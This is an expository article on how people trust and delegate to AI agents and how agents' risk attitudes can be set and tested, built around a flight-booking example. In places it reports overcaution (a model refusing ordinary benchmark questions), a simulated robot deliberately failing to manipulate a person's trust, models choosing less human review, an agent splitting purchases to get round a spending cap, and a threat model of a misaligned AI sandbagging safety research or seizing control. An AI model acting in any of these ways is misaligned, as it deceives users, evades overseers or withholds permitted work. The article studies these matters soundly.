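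The team earned 1 point if the robot cleared a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It lost no points if the robot dropped a bottle, but lost 4 if it dropped the can and 9 if it dropped the glass. If the person stepped in, the team scored 0. Letting the robot continue therefore scores more on average than stepping in only if the robot's chance of success is above two thirds for the can and three quarters for the glass.

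Trust is hidden from the robot, so it plans as follows:

1. It keeps a probability for each level of trust, from 1 to 7.
2. For each object, it predicts how likely a person at each level is to step in.
3. It updates its estimate of trust from whether the person steps in and whether the robot succeeds. If trust was θ, the expected new level is αθ + β, with different values of α and β for each kind of event.
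4. It chooses the action with the best expected total score, including the effect on what the person will do later.

The researchers fitted this model to data from 222 people online. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further when it had been high.

The planner started with the bottles and left the glass until last, whereas a robot that ignored trust reached for the glass first. In an online test with 201 people, participants stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass with the planner than with the other robot. In a test with 20 people and a real arm, nobody stepped in for the can with the planner, and participants stepped in 71% less often for the glass.

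The robot never failed in these tests, so people were right to let it continue. But always starting with the safest object would probably have worked about as well. Average reported trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. The model that included trust fitted people's behaviour only slightly better than one without it, despite having more parameters.

Chen and colleagues also tested, in simulation but not with people, a robot that would drop the glass 90% of the time. It first reached for the can to see whether the person would step in. If they didn't, it deliberately failed to lift the bottles, so that the person would trust it less and take the glass themselves. It averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a robot that maximised trust.

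Later planners track similar hidden states. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) plans a robot's route when a person may take over. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) treats trust as either high or low and lets the robot's response after a failed delivery affect it.

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, apply the idea to a self-driving car that repeatedly has to merge in front of the same driver. The car tracks how far the driver expects it to give way. Thirty people in a driving simulator met each of three versions of the car 20 times. They trusted the predictable version most, giving it a median rating of 5 out of 7, but it was the worst at merging because they learned to exploit it and stopped letting it in. They yielded more to an unpredictable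 version, but rated their trust in it at 2. A third version became unpredictable only when it had succeeded in fewer than three of its last five merges or the driver seemed to expect it to give way. Drivers yielded to it about as much as to the unpredictable version and rated their trust in it at 3.

### Fitting advice to the user's trust

An adviser can also change how it presents its advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), doctors diagnosed 30 cases with a simulated AI and rated their trust in it after each one. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

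The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its advice when trust was 4 out of 10 or lower, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was 9 or 10. This reduced both kinds of error. In a further test, people answered science questions with help from a real language model. The changes raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8% at moments of low or high trust. Giving supporting reasons every time was less useful and made the doctors less accurate. A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance.

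However, the system relied on participants to report how much they trusted it. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of each session, their best estimate correlated only at about 0.5 with what people reported. The method also responds to the level of trust regardless of whether the agent deserves it, so users who rightly trusted an excellent agent would keep getting reasons to doubt it.

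### When an agent may influence trust

Any agent affects trust by doing its job well or badly, so the ethical question is which other methods it may use. If a robot arm drops a sealed bottle on purpose so that a person won't trust it with a glass, the person wrongly believes the arm is bad at handling bottles and may take over work it does well. Once people know that robots sometimes fail on purpose, they also learn much less from a failure. The best argument for deliberate failure here is that dropping the sealed bottle does no harm, the arm cannot speak, and the person is spared a broken glass. But a warning light beside the arm would protect the glass without deceiving anyone.

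A useful test is whether the method would still work if the person knew about it. Honest reasons and pauses would still work, but deliberate failure would not. Another of Srinivasan and Thomason's ideas also fails this test. It was to tell distrustful users that the AI was thinking when it was doing no extra reasoning, and it didn't improve people's decisions. They recommend telling users that an assistant is modelling their trust, which would make such tricks harder to use.

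Starting with easy tasks builds deserved trust only if success at them is evidence that the agent can do the harder ones. A robot that handles bottles well but drops glasses would build trust it doesn't deserve if it started with bottles. So would a booking agent that used its record of finding cheap flights to persuade someone to let it manage their pension.

Passing the test isn't always enough. Drivers might still yield to an unpredictable car if they knew why it behaved that way, but they never agreed to this behavior and found it uncomfortable. As with other risks to third parties, the car's owner shouldn't decide whether this is acceptable.

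### Reporting odds and reasons

Before it buys Fare B, the agent should tell the traveller the chance of a move and what they could save or lose. It should also explain what its forecast is based on, especially if the client is new, because that helps the traveller see when to override it.

The operator can add a record that no single traveller could collect. Suppose the agent forecasts a 20% chance that a meeting will move, and does so for 1,000 independent meetings. If the forecasts are accurate, the share that moved should be within about 2.5 percentage points of 20% in 95% of such samples. A sample this large easily distinguishes a true chance of 20% from one of 35%. Someone other than the operator should check the record so that users can believe it.

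Afterwards, the agent should show the original odds again, whether the result was good or bad. If it does this only after a $750 bill, it will seem to be making excuses. It should also tell users that a saving of $150 is weak evidence that the decision was sound.

Developers need to test these displays, because more information doesn't always help. In preliminary results on lending decisions, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) found that people were worse at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones when they also saw a predicted outcome. Showing both possible outcomes with their odds may avoid this problem, but the study did not test that.

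### Long use and rare losses

These experiments show little about how people rely on an agent over months, or after it has cost them a lot of money. Biswas and colleagues used ten trials per task, and Srinivasan and Thomason used 30 problems with a bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer. In both studies, participants learned immediately whether the AI had been right, whereas a traveller may wait weeks to find out. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) notes that much research on trust in robots has used scripted behaviour, simulations or a hidden human operator.

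Short studies are especially unlikely to capture rare losses. If each of an agent's decisions has a 1% chance of ending in disaster, about 90% of people will see no disaster in ten trials, and 74% will see none in 30. Even after 50 real bookings, about 60% of users would have seen only good results, and nobody knows how they would react to the first bad one.

A booking company could find out by following its customers for a year or two. Among travellers who bought Fare B on the same accurate forecast, chance largely decides who gets the $750 bill. The company could ask all of them beforehand how much they trust the agent, then compare how the lucky and unlucky travellers use it afterwards.

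## Setting limits on what the agent may risk for someone

A traveller who trusts a booking agent exactly as much as it deserves still has to decide how much money it may put at risk. Delegation gives an agent authority to decide within stated limits, and economists study how to set those limits as part of the principal-agent problem. The principal is the person who delegates, here the user, and the agent is whoever acts for them. In the textbook case, a fund manager has interests of their own and the client can't watch every trade. A booking program may have no interests of its own, but it chooses actions using a score its developer gave it. If that score leaves out something the user cares about, the result can be much the same as if the program were selfish.

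### How a target changes the risks an agent takes

Suppose a developer scores the agent on how often it keeps the total cost of a trip below $300. Fare A costs $400 and never meets the target, while Fare B meets it whenever the meeting stays. The agent therefore books B for every user, including the one who finds B as bad as paying $420. It would still book B if the meeting had a 90% chance of moving, raising B's expected cost to $700, or if a replacement ticket cost $50,000. With a target of $500, it would book A for everyone, even if the meeting had only a 1% chance of moving. The target therefore fixes the agent's attitude to risk, though the developer may have thought of it only as a cost target.

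A target that covers several trips makes the agent's attitude to risk change between trips, even when the odds and the user stay the same. Suppose two trips must cost less than $700 in total. If the first cost $250, the agent books A for the second, because the total is then certain to be $650. If the first cost $400, the agent books B, because only B can still meet the target.

### Agents that can run out of resources

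Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study a more general version of this problem. Their agent starts with a budget, and each result adds to the budget or reduces it. If the budget reaches zero, the agent stops. It earns nothing more, but it also doesn't answer for any loss beyond what it had left. With a budget of b, a result worth R therefore counts for the agent as

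max(−b, R)

The agent maximises the sum of these amounts over the time it has, and nobody has told it to seek or avoid risk. But the limit on its losses encourages gambling, while the rewards it would miss by stopping encourage caution. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the balance depends on the budget and the time left:

- With a large enough budget, the agent picks the action with the best average result.
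- With a small budget and a long time ahead, it tends to pick whatever is most likely to keep it going.
- With a small budget and little time left, it tends to pick the action with the most to gain, however bad the possible loss.

In the main example, an assistant answers someone with limited patience. The budget is the person's goodwill, and the person ends the conversation when it runs out.

| Reply | Possible results | Average for the person | Average for an agent with 10 points left |
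|---|---|---|---|
| Vague request for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

With 10 points and one exchange left, the agent gives the very detailed answer, because it can lose only 10 of the 100 points at stake. The person bears the whole loss and would be better off with the moderate answer. When conversations reach some length between 100 and 200 exchanges, the agent stops taking that gamble and makes vague requests to build goodwill slowly, so a developer who watched it only in long conversations would think it too cautious.

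The user and the agent can also have different time horizons. A user may care about a whole year's travel, while the agent plans only to the end of the month, so it has little to lose by gambling near the end of each month.

### Why larger penalties may not help

Punishing the bad outcome more would not affect an agent with 10 points left, because it would lose only 10 even if the worst result in the example were −1,000 instead of −100. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest rewarding outcomes that only a safer action can produce. A bonus of more than 8 points for a neutral reaction would work here, because only the vague request leads to one. The vague request is safe but not very helpful, and the person would get it instead of the moderate answer.

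This difficulty arises partly because the principal in the model can reward outcomes but not actions. A software developer often has simpler remedies, such as forbidding the risky action or continuing to count losses after the agent has stopped. In the fare example, the agent's score should include the whole $750 even if its budget was $300.

The researchers also tested several language models on a coin game. The player has $1 and three rounds. A silver coin always pays $1, and a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. Someone who never has to pay a debt should start with gold, because the expected final sum is $6.88, compared with $6.50 after starting with silver. But if the player's employer has to pay the debts, that plan leaves the employer with $1.25 on average, while choosing silver every time would leave $4.

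Three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold, but switched to silver when the game had ten rounds or when instructed to answer without thinking. Two models without extended reasoning chose silver throughout. The researchers present this only as an illustration. The prompt also didn't specify who would pay a debt, so the models may have treated it as just a game. Developers still have reason to test capable models near the end of a budget, since models that plan better are more likely to find such loopholes.

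### What each kind of limit controls

Users and developers can restrict an agent directly, whatever its score. Each kind of limit can push the agent towards a different fare.

| Limit | What it controls | How it can distort the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap of $300 per purchase | Money leaving the account at one time | Rules out A and allows B, which may cost $750 in the end |
| Loss cap of $600 per trip | The worst total cost | Rules out B, even if the meeting has a one-in-a-thousand chance of moving |
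| List of permitted actions, such as "changeable fares only" | The kind of action | Allows A even at $900 |
| Approval for irreversible steps | Purchases that the user can't reverse | An agent that gains from finishing quickly may book A to avoid waiting |
| Right to override | Whatever the user notices in time | Gives no protection once the agent has bought B |

The spending cap is the most misleading, because it looks cautious. If the meeting moves, the $500 replacement ticket also exceeds the cap, so the agent has to go back to the user, who by then has little choice but to pay. An agent may also get round the cap by buying the outward and return flights separately. A cap on total spending prevents that, but an agent with $260 left for the last trip can afford only Fare B.

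A loss cap is the natural limit for a user who fears one ruinous bill, with an option for the agent to ask for an exception. The agent could then book anything that can't cost more than $600, and propose B when the chance of a move is very small. To apply the cap, the agent must know the worst possible loss, which is easy to work out for a fare with fixed terms but much harder for shares or software.

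Coding agents rely more on limiting which actions are allowed and which need approval. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code can only read files by default, needs explicit approval to edit them or run commands, and can write only within the folder where the user started it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems, along with five commercial agents. Few of the research systems let users change or withdraw a permission they had given. Most of the commercial agents did, but the only way they offered to avoid constant permission requests was an automated check that users couldn't always control.

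Allowing an agent to do something is also different from asking it to. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked it to do. For example, a traveller who lets an agent spend up to $600 on a flight hasn't asked it to spend the full $600.

Limits need more care when one agent passes work to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes granting standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks, narrowing permissions at each hand-over, and automatically withdrawing all of them if something looks wrong. An agent also has to divide its loss cap among its helpers. If a booking agent with a $600 cap gives three helpers a $600 cap each, the user may lose $1,800.

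### What people say they would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person judged nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, drawn from a set of 45. People were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than professional work or matters of physical or mental health. They were also more willing if they trusted the agent, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money, and less willing if they thought they would lose some personal fulfilment. In their written answers, many favoured what the researchers call bounded autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work while a person stays involved, supervises or has the final say.

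Developers give similar answers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that in 59% of responses about giving coding agents more autonomy, developers asked for limits on the agent, a way to observe its work, or a way to reverse its actions. They mentioned reliability in 66%.

These answers describe what people would like. They don't show how closely people will supervise an agent when they are busy, or whether they will let it make decisions that have consequences.

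### What people hand over in experiments

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which payments depended on the decisions. Participants delegated too little to both an AI and a human, even when they knew the delegate performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent distrust of algorithms may largely be a wish to keep control. If so, a better accuracy record alone won't persuade these users to delegate, though a real right to override the agent might help.

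*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments, with 5,639 participants, on whether people would delegate a moral decision to an AI. Participants could choose between a $5 donation for one child's mosquito net and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children, or they could delegate the choice. Depending on their group, they could delegate it either to an AI or to another participant. Those who delegated wouldn't learn which donation was made.

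In the first experiment, mostly with students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In the second, with broader German and US samples, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Most people still decided for themselves, as in the laboratory study. Real consequences raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7%, but lowered delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%.

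Hüholt and Szech think people partly want to escape responsibility, and talk themselves into believing that the AI will choose well. When participants could delegate to an AI, they rated AI's ability at 2.81 out of 5 if the donation was real and 2.63 if it was hypothetical. When they could delegate to a person instead, their rating of AI didn't change. This fits the explanation, but the difference is small, and people may also have thought more about the AI's abilities when the decision mattered.

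The stated reasons from the first experiment are ambiguous too. Among those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would decide better and 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. People may have sincerely believed that the AI would decide better, or they may have found this a more respectable excuse than handing over responsibility. They had little basis for the belief, since the researchers had told them nothing about the AI's quality and had in fact trained it on other participants' choices.

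### Advice compared with automatic execution

How much people delegate also depends on what happens if they do nothing. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, invited 1,000 people in the UK to a ten-week investment experiment with a starting sum of £50. One group invested alone. Another received advice from an algorithm tuned to each person's attitude to risk. For a third group, the algorithm carried out its own recommendations unless the investor overruled them.

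Almost 80% of those invited joined in every group, so the promise of an algorithm didn't attract more people. But by the final round, about 38% of those investing alone had moved all their money into cash, compared with 25% of those who received advice and 0.4% of those with automatic execution. Investors with automatic execution were nearly £7.50 better off than those investing alone, measured in certainty equivalents.

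That is a large gain on £50, but it depends on accurate measurements of each person's attitude to risk. Lambrecht and colleagues used the same measurements to tune the algorithm and to value the results. Such measurements are often unreliable, so the true gain may be smaller. The inertia that keeps people in a good default portfolio could also keep them in a bad one.

### How supervision changes with use

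Experienced users of coding agents tend to give them more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reported by The Decoder, found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each action and instead intervene when something goes wrong. Another possible reason is that people who dislike giving an agent freedom stop using it long before their 750th session.

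Fatigue probably contributes as well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But when Anthropic replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command in a test with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, but the decline within a session is still a good reason not to rely on constant approvals.

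Rules that people set in advance could reduce the number of requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass.

| How participants controlled the agent | Unrequested actions blocked | Share approved when the agent asked |
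|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 60% | 40% |
| Decided only the cases that an automated review passed to them | 54% | 46% |
| Set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 40% | 67% |

Participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, so the agent still referred most decisions to them. They then approved more of the unrequested actions than the other groups did. Yan's data don't show why, but people who have written their own rules may feel they are already protected. Approval wasn't always a mistake. All 31 rule-writers whom the agent asked let it phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome.

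People also don't seem to automatically supervise risky actions more closely. In Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues' *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), 73 students managed posts and user accounts on a test website, most with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant showed no clear tendency to avoid delegating deletions, and differences between people explained about half the variation in how much they used it. However, the deletions affected only test data.

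*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts its own permissions, taking more freedom where the developer has approved its work and less on unfamiliar ground. This saves developers from writing rules they can't easily foresee needing. But if they approve things because they are tired, the agent may mistake their fatigue for trust. It would be safer to let approvals widen permissions only for actions that are easy to reverse, and to leave the loss cap where the user set it.

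### What remains disputed about consent and blame

It is debatable whether a user who approves Fare B as the sixtieth request of the day has consented to a possible $750 bill. The user could have refused, which arguably makes the choice theirs, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that developers who felt more burdened by monitoring and interruptions were more likely to say that they approved code they didn't fully understand. If the user consents in advance to a rule such as "book whatever is cheapest", the rule may cover cases they never imagined. With automatic execution, the user may never have considered the particular choice.

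Consent seems strongest when the user sees the total exposure and has a real alternative. A traveller who reads "up to $750 on any trip, with about a one-in-five chance" and keeps that setting has consented more fully than someone who clicked through sixty requests. Asking users to approve a whole plan may also work better than asking them to approve single steps. The 39% rejection rate for plans is encouraging, though people may reject plans more often because plans contain more to dislike.

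The evidence on blame is mixed. Hüholt and Szech cite research in which people blamed an AI less than a person for the same moral violation, and punished someone less for a bad result if they had delegated the task to a machine. Other studies they cite found that people rewarded someone less for delegating to a machine than to a person, and that people's sense of responsibility was much the same in teams with an AI as in all-human teams. People also gave an AI more of the responsibility for their own misdeeds than for other people's.

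If delegating to a machine does reduce blame, some people will delegate for that reason, even when the machine makes worse decisions. An ordinary user's sense of having done nothing wrong is poor evidence about who should answer for the result. A record of who set the $600 limit, and what the agent told them about the odds, would make it harder for the user or the developer to blame the machine afterwards.

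## Building a risk attitude into a model and testing it

A $600 loss cap rules out some bookings, but the agent still has to choose among the rest. If a language model makes that choice, the result depends on the model's own attitude to risk unless the developer supplies a different one. The developer can supply one with a prompt, a persona, extra training, or a decision rule that runs outside the model.

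### Ways to set the attitude

Prompting is the easiest way to give a model a risk attitude, and each user can have a different prompt. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a risk-averse character into the standing instructions of four models from the Qwen and Gemma families, and all four readily adopted it. But the attitude disappears when the instructions are removed. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* also reports that attitudes set in the prompt mostly failed to carry over to new choices, while trained ones lasted.

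A persona describes a person, such as a retired teacher with modest savings, and the model must infer how much risk that person would take. Liu, Tang and colleagues found in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* that models did this reasonably well in simple cases and worse in complex ones. Personas also rely on stereotypes, so a model may misjudge a retired teacher who invests boldly.

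Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, builds the attitude into the model itself. The usual drawback is that every user gets the same attitude. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model whose degree of risk aversion people can set each time they use it. Their method uses CVaR to limit rare harmful outputs, so a developer would have to adapt it to choose between fares.

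With an outer decision rule, the model only reads the fare terms and estimates the chance of a move. Ordinary code then calculates Fare B's score, such as $350 + $400λ, and compares it with $400. The developer can set λ exactly, change it for each user and check the arithmetic afterwards. However, the score still depends on the model's estimate. If the model estimates 0.32 instead of 0.2, the code will book Fare A even for a user who cares only about expected cost. The rule also covers only the decisions that someone routes through it, and a coding agent makes thousands of small choices that nobody will put in a table. An outer rule seems the best of the four methods for booking fares, but open-ended work needs a prompt or training.

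Ordinary training also affects a model's attitude to risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk. Yet, as noted earlier, the newest models are mostly closer to risk neutrality. Both findings could be true if some other part of training, such as practice at mathematics, has a stronger opposite effect.

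### Measuring a certainty equivalent

In a benchmark published in November 2026 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Mikaelson and colleagues adapt the price lists that economists use with people. In the basic test, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. The researchers offer each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times and estimate the amount at which the model switches to the sure option. For a risk-neutral model, the estimate is about 9.5 instead of 10, apparently because the model takes the sure 10 when the options tie.

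A single score means little if it changes with the wording, so the researchers measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same question and how far it moved when they changed details that shouldn't matter. They swapped the order of the options, wrote 37 rewordings with the same content, and added 31 remarks, such as that a financial adviser would review the answer. The table gives some of the results in tokens, where lower figures mean a steadier model.

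| Model | Variation across repeats | Shift when the options swap places | Shift when the sure amounts appear together instead of separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's text calls Claude Opus 5 "substantially more stable" than the others, but these figures show it was the least stable of the four.

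Among fifteen OpenAI models, later generations were mostly more consistent and closer to risk neutrality. The full-size models' certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that both changes have the same cause, because a model that calculates the expected value and acts on it will be risk neutral and will give the same answer however the question is asked. Older models were closer to neutral when they could see all the sure amounts at once or had to reason before answering, which supports this explanation because both conditions make the calculation easier.

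Risk aversion can be steady too. When a low result would close a bridge or trigger the seizure of a bank, models avoided the gamble, and rewording the scenario hardly changed their answers. Rewording changed their answers much more when a low result just meant less revenue or fewer trips. Models seem to be steady when one rule clearly fits the situation, whatever that rule is. Steadiness is therefore only a minimum requirement, since an agent that booked Fare B for everyone would be steady but wrong for many of its users.

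### How nine models behaved as the situation changed

The main part of the benchmark covers nine models and asks whether their attitudes hold when the stakes, the beneficiary or the subject changes.

Some models became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. The researchers offered gambles with even odds of paying half or one and a half times a given sum, and raised the sum from $10 to $10 million. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to neutral throughout. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of the expected value to avoid the gamble at $10 and 24% at $10 million, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from nothing to about 8%. Constant absolute risk aversion doesn't describe this pattern well. When fitted to Sonnet's choices at $10, it predicts that the model would accept barely more than $5 million for sure in place of the largest gamble, but the actual figure was about $7.6 million. A developer who has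 tested an agent only at small stakes should test it again at large ones before it handles large sums.

Five of the nine models also chose differently depending on who would get the tokens. The table shows four of them, with GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a human | Choosing for another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
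| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Extra caution on behalf of an unknown human is a reasonable default, though a user who wants Fare B will have to correct it. The models also grew more cautious when the tokens stood for something, such as money for a person or computing power for an AI. Of the 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 were towards the sure amount.

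The models differed most on thirteen realistic scenarios. Most models chose by expected value in nearly all of them, but Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six. In one of the six, a pension fund for teachers can earn a certain 5.5% a year or take an even chance of 12% or 2%. In a sample reply, Opus 5 acknowledged that the gamble had the higher average but took the sure return, because pensions are fixed promises and the teachers hadn't agreed to the risk. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk averse in this scenario, but in almost none of the others.

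In another scenario, the options set how many of its decisions an AI may make without human review. The gamble gives it either 80 or 10 of every 100, for an average of 45. In sample replies, Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 over the gamble, explaining that oversight catches errors it can't see itself. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a guaranteed 34, explaining that 45 is more. A model's stated reasons may not be what drove its choice, but it is worrying for a model to treat freedom from oversight as a quantity to maximise, even if it is only doing arithmetic.

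Such details affected older models' choices more. After allowing for the size and spread of each gamble, the researchers found that context shifted GPT-4o's choices in 10 of their test situations and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13. It shifted their successors' choices in only one, the pension fund. The older models could generally do the arithmetic. Most models, old and new, stated an expected value in at least 93% of the replies that went against it, and they seldom got it wrong. Among replies that followed the expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. That makes the newer model easier to predict, but also more likely to overlook that a traveller has only $300 in the bank.

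Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that the researchers left it out of the main comparison. In the plain version of the test, it refused every question about tokens for itself and 69% of those about tokens for a human. Opus 5 refused none. Opus 5.5 refused the autonomy question 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. A real attitude to risk wouldn't depend so heavily on the order, so these refusals shouldn't be read as extreme caution. A developer should count them as missing answers, and also as a practical problem, since an agent that refuses to choose a ticket leaves the traveller without one.

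All the gambles in the benchmark were hypothetical and had even odds. A model that is risk-neutral at even odds may still give too much weight to a smaller chance, such as the 20% chance of a large bill in the fare example. The benchmark also doesn't separate dislike of risk from the diminishing value of money. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does when it acts as an agent.

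### Stated odds and lists of outcomes

A booking agent may read that a meeting has a 20% chance of moving, or it may see a client's calendar in which four of the last 20 meetings moved. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* compares how 20 models and 360 people respond to these two ways of presenting risk. The models read a list of 20 or 100 past results rather than experiencing the outcomes, so the test is only a rough counterpart of the description-experience gap in people.

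The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always chose the option with the higher average, regardless of the order of the options or whether the prompt described gains or losses. Both factors affected the choices of conversational models such as GPT-4.1. These models' choices also changed a lot when a list replaced the stated odds, while those of the leading reasoning models changed only moderately. Among smaller open models, even the reasoning versions' choices changed sharply. Comparing versions of the same open model suggests that training in mathematical reasoning explains most of the difference between the two groups, which is consistent with the shift towards risk neutrality in the 2026 benchmark.

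The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and its leading models date from 2025, so the exact figures will become dated. The remedy still takes little work, because the agent's software can count the moved meetings itself and give the model the frequency and the number of records.

### A test for the booking agent

General benchmarks help a developer pick a model. The finished agent needs a test on its own task, with its real prompt and tools.

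1. *Find the switching price.* Put the agent through the earlier price list of fares many times. For a user who finds B as bad as paying $420, it should buy the changeable ticket up to that price and B above it.
2. *Change what shouldn't matter.* Reverse the order, reword the terms, and replace the stated odds with a calendar. The switching price should stay where it was.
3. *Change what should matter.* Use another user's attitude, a 40% chance of a move, or prices ten times as high. The switching price should move as far as the chosen decision rule implies.
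4. *Watch it act.* Let the agent buy tickets on a copy of the website, because what a model says it would choose may differ from what it does.
5. *Weigh the mistakes.* Record refusals separately, and score each error by what it would cost that user.

### Risk aversion as a safeguard

The risks discussed so far have been the user's, but an AI may also control resources of its own, such as money or computing power. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues that developers should train AIs to value each additional unit of these resources less than the last, in case the AIs turn out to be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

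Suppose such an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing control of everything. If it is risk neutral in resources, people would have to offer it more than half of everything to make cooperation the better choice. Now suppose instead that it has constant absolute risk aversion, with utility

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is its wealth in dollars. No prize, however large, is worth more than 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, it prefers to cooperate when

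0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

A payment of $394 is enough, or about 10 cents a day when spread over time at a 10% discount rate. Forethought recommends paying many times more, both to leave a margin for error and because AIs may deserve fair treatment.

A fairly wide range of coefficients would work, though the coefficient can be too high as well as too low. With a coefficient above about 0.07, an AI would be so cautious that it would steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. A coefficient of 0.000001 would raise the payment needed for cooperation to about $3.94 million, which people might still be able to afford to pay a very capable AI.

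Forethought argues that an aligned AI with this attitude could remain useful, because an agent can be cautious with its own money and still take risks on someone else's behalf. Hedge funds, for example, pay traders who are careful with their own savings in ways that encourage them to take risks with the fund's money. A misaligned AI might even become more useful. It could have a reason to do safety research badly on purpose, since good research would make rebellion harder. If an honest result would cut the chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of everything in return for honest work, but the cautious one would want about $2.

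### Objections and replies

The scheme fails against an AI that is more confident of winning than of being paid. If it puts the chance of payment at 49% and the chance of a successful rebellion at 50%, no payment will be large enough. Forethought accepts this, and hopes that deals with weaker AIs would help people align the stronger ones that follow. That benefit is real, but it depends on people using the time before those stronger AIs arrive well.

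Risk aversion may also conflict with the motives developers want. An AI that cares only about human welfare, and is risk averse about it, might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because it slightly raised the chance of a disaster. Forethought replies that paying the AI would often persuade it to comply, since it could spend the money on making a disaster less severe. But if an instruction multiplied a tiny risk by 1,000, the AI would have to be more than 99.9% sure that it would still receive and spend its payment if the disaster happened. Forethought therefore advises against combining this attitude to risk with the unconstrained pursuit of welfare, and favours AIs that follow instructions within limits.

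Payment also works best when people can check the work, and much safety research is hard to check. Forethought suggests promising to pay once people can judge the results. In the earlier example, a five-year delay raises the payment from $394 to about $633. This assumes the AI is willing to wait.

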